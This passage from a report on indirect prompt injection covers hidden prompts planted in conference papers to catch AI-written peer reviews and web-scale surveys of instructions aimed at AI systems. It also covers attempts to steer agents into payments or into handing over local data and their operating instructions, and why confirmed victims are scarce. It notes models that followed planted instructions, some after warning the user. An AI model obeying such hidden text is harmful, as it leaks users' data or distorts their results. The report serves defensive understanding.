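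NeurIPS, another large AI conference, hid detection text in its papers in 2026. The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference’s use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026) reports the objections. Sören Auer, a computer scientist who was reviewing eight of the papers, found some of the hidden text because he sometimes converts PDFs to Word documents, which made it visible. He assumed the authors had put it there and initially rejected the first paper. He changed his mind after he found similar text in a second paper and saw other reviewers discussing it online. The organisers have been telling reviewers who notice the text not to penalise the authors.

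Auer's mistake was reasonable because the file didn't show who had written the instruction. Software that screens for hidden text could find the instruction, but it also couldn't determine whether a cheating author or the conference had added it. Auer thinks such traps damage the trust that peer review depends on. Nihar Shah, who led the ICML effort, reports "overwhelming support" from researchers tired of AI-written reviews.

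### Counting attempts

Planted instructions are easiest to count on web pages, because public archives store billions of pages. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Zhang and colleagues (2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses on 24.8 million hosts and confirmed 15,387 instructions to AI systems on 11,722 pages, or roughly one page in 100,000.

Few of the instructions resembled the attack on the bookkeeper. They had these aims, and some had more than one:

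| Aim of the instruction | Instances | Hosts |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupt the AI system, mostly by making it produce nonsense | 8,894 | 1,864 |
| Protect personal information or copyright | 4,093 | 1,795 |
| Identify visitors that are AI systems | 3,096 | 245 |
| Override earlier instructions, with no clear purpose | 2,632 | 121 |
| Promote a product, source or person | 1,521 | 139 |
| Obtain confidential data | 13 | 10 |

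The promotional group includes 48 instructions that favour job candidates. Hiring sites also use such instructions to catch applicants who have an AI agent fill in the form.

About 80% of the instructions came from the sites' operators, and only 1.4% came from users who had posted comments or similar content. So most came from website owners annoyed by automated visitors, not from criminals who had broken into someone else's page. The practice isn't new, since two thirds of the affected pages with an archived copy from a year earlier already contained an instruction then. This comparison can't show whether the total is growing, because it leaves out pages whose owners have since removed an instruction.

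Khodayari and colleagues then gave 100 of the pages to 13 models and asked for a summary. The models followed the planted instruction in 81 of 5,200 runs, or 1.6%. When the software had reduced the page to plain text, small models followed it in 8.0% of runs, compared with 2.4% to 3.4% for the other groups of models. Plain text was the riskiest format because most of the instructions were in parts of the page that a browser doesn't display, and removing the page's code also removed the evidence that they were hidden. In six runs, a model warned the user about the instruction but still followed it.

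These success rates are far below the 80% that ICML's organisers achieved, although in both cases a model was reading a document and writing about it. The models differed, but the difference in instructions probably mattered more. Almost all the instructions on the web told the model to abandon its task, often crudely, while ICML's asked for a small addition to the task. So the fact that most attempts on the web failed is poor evidence that products could withstand a careful attacker.

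Google ran a similar search in April 2026, using an archive that adds two to three billion pages a month. It searched for known phrases, had Gemini judge the intent of each match, and then had people check the results. Most of the initial matches were harmless articles about prompt injection. The genuine injections were mainly pranks, attempts to promote a business, guidance for AI summaries, and efforts to keep AI systems away. A few aimed to steal data or delete files, and Google judged these unsophisticated.

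Instructions that Google classed as malicious increased by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google published no absolute number, so the increase could be from 100 to 132 or from 10,000 to 13,200. Most of the pages that Khodayari and colleagues found came from Common Crawl, the archive that Google also used. The two studies' agreement that data theft is rare on the open web is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between separate samples would be.

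Check Point, a security company, reports that long malicious prompts rose about fivefold between March and May 2026 and approached 1% of all the prompts it observed (Check Point Research, *AI Security Report 2026*, 2026). That implies about 0.2% in March. The company infers that indirect injection is becoming more important, since attacks through documents and agents tend to be long. But ordinary prompts may be getting longer too, as people give agents more to read. The figure is also a count of detections, and a detector that wrongly flagged one prompt in 200 would account for about half of the May total.

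| Source | Counted | Out of | Result | Interest in the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Khodayari and colleagues | Confirmed instructions to AI systems | 1.2 billion web addresses | Found on 11,722 pages | Academic research |
| Google | Malicious instructions | 2–3 billion pages per monthly archive | Up 32% in three months; no total | Sells AI agents and has to defend them |
| Check Point Research | Long malicious prompts | Prompts the company observed | Near 1%, up about fivefold in two months | Sells protection for AI systems |

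Other security companies report individual attempts with a more obviously criminal purpose. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Zscaler found websites that tried to steer AI agents into making cryptocurrency payments. *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reports that criminals were developing tools for such attacks by August 2026. These companies profit from concern about prompt injection, which is a reason to treat their growth figures with care. This matters less for single examples, which depend only on whether the malicious website exists.

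Companies as well as criminals may try to get at private data. In December 2026, Alibaba Cloud, one of the largest Chinese providers of computing services, said it would stop sending AI agents prompts that asked for local data and for the agents' operating instructions. It had used the prompts to combat abuse of its services, according to The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026). A user whose agent complied would have lost control of that data, whatever the company's reasons.

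These counts cover only text, because searching a page's code or wording for phrases cannot find instructions in photographs or recordings. EchoLeak arrived as an email, the Cowork attack as a Word document and the peer-review cases as PDFs. None of them is a confirmed attack through audio, and none depended on an image or a screenshot. For those formats, the evidence discussed here comes only from laboratory tests.

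### Why confirmed victims are hard to find

None of these cases includes a named organisation that lost data because its AI system followed a stranger's hidden instruction. Microsoft reported no exploitation of EchoLeak, and the theft from Cowork was staged. The Center for Internet Security (CIS), a US non-profit that advises state and local governments among others, refers to real attackers who used prompt injection to steal credentials and internal documents. But CIS names no victim in its announcement, so nobody can check what happened.

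Reports of crimes committed with AI are easy to mistake for confirmed cases of injection. Check Point describes a breach of several Mexican government agencies in which the attackers used AI for hands-on work. They ran the AI themselves, so this was not an injection through content that an agency's own assistant had read.

There may be few victims partly because few attacks have succeeded. Google says this is because injection used to be difficult and the AI systems it compromised often couldn't act reliably enough to be useful to a criminal. Google expects both obstacles to shrink as agents improve.

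Successful attacks could also be going unrecorded. For an attack to become public, the victim has to notice the loss, trace it to an instruction in a file or message, and disclose it. If each step happened half the time, the public would hear of one attack in eight. Nobody knows the real proportions, but tracing the loss looks especially difficult. The assistant would have permission to send messages and would send the firm's files from the bookkeeper's own account. A firm that hadn't kept the original invoice would have little reason to suspect the invoice.

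Attacks that only change an answer are even harder to detect, because no data leaves the firm. If hidden text made an assistant recommend one supplier over another, the bookkeeper would see an ordinary recommendation. ICML could count its 795 reviews only because it had planted the phrases and knew which pair to look for in each review.
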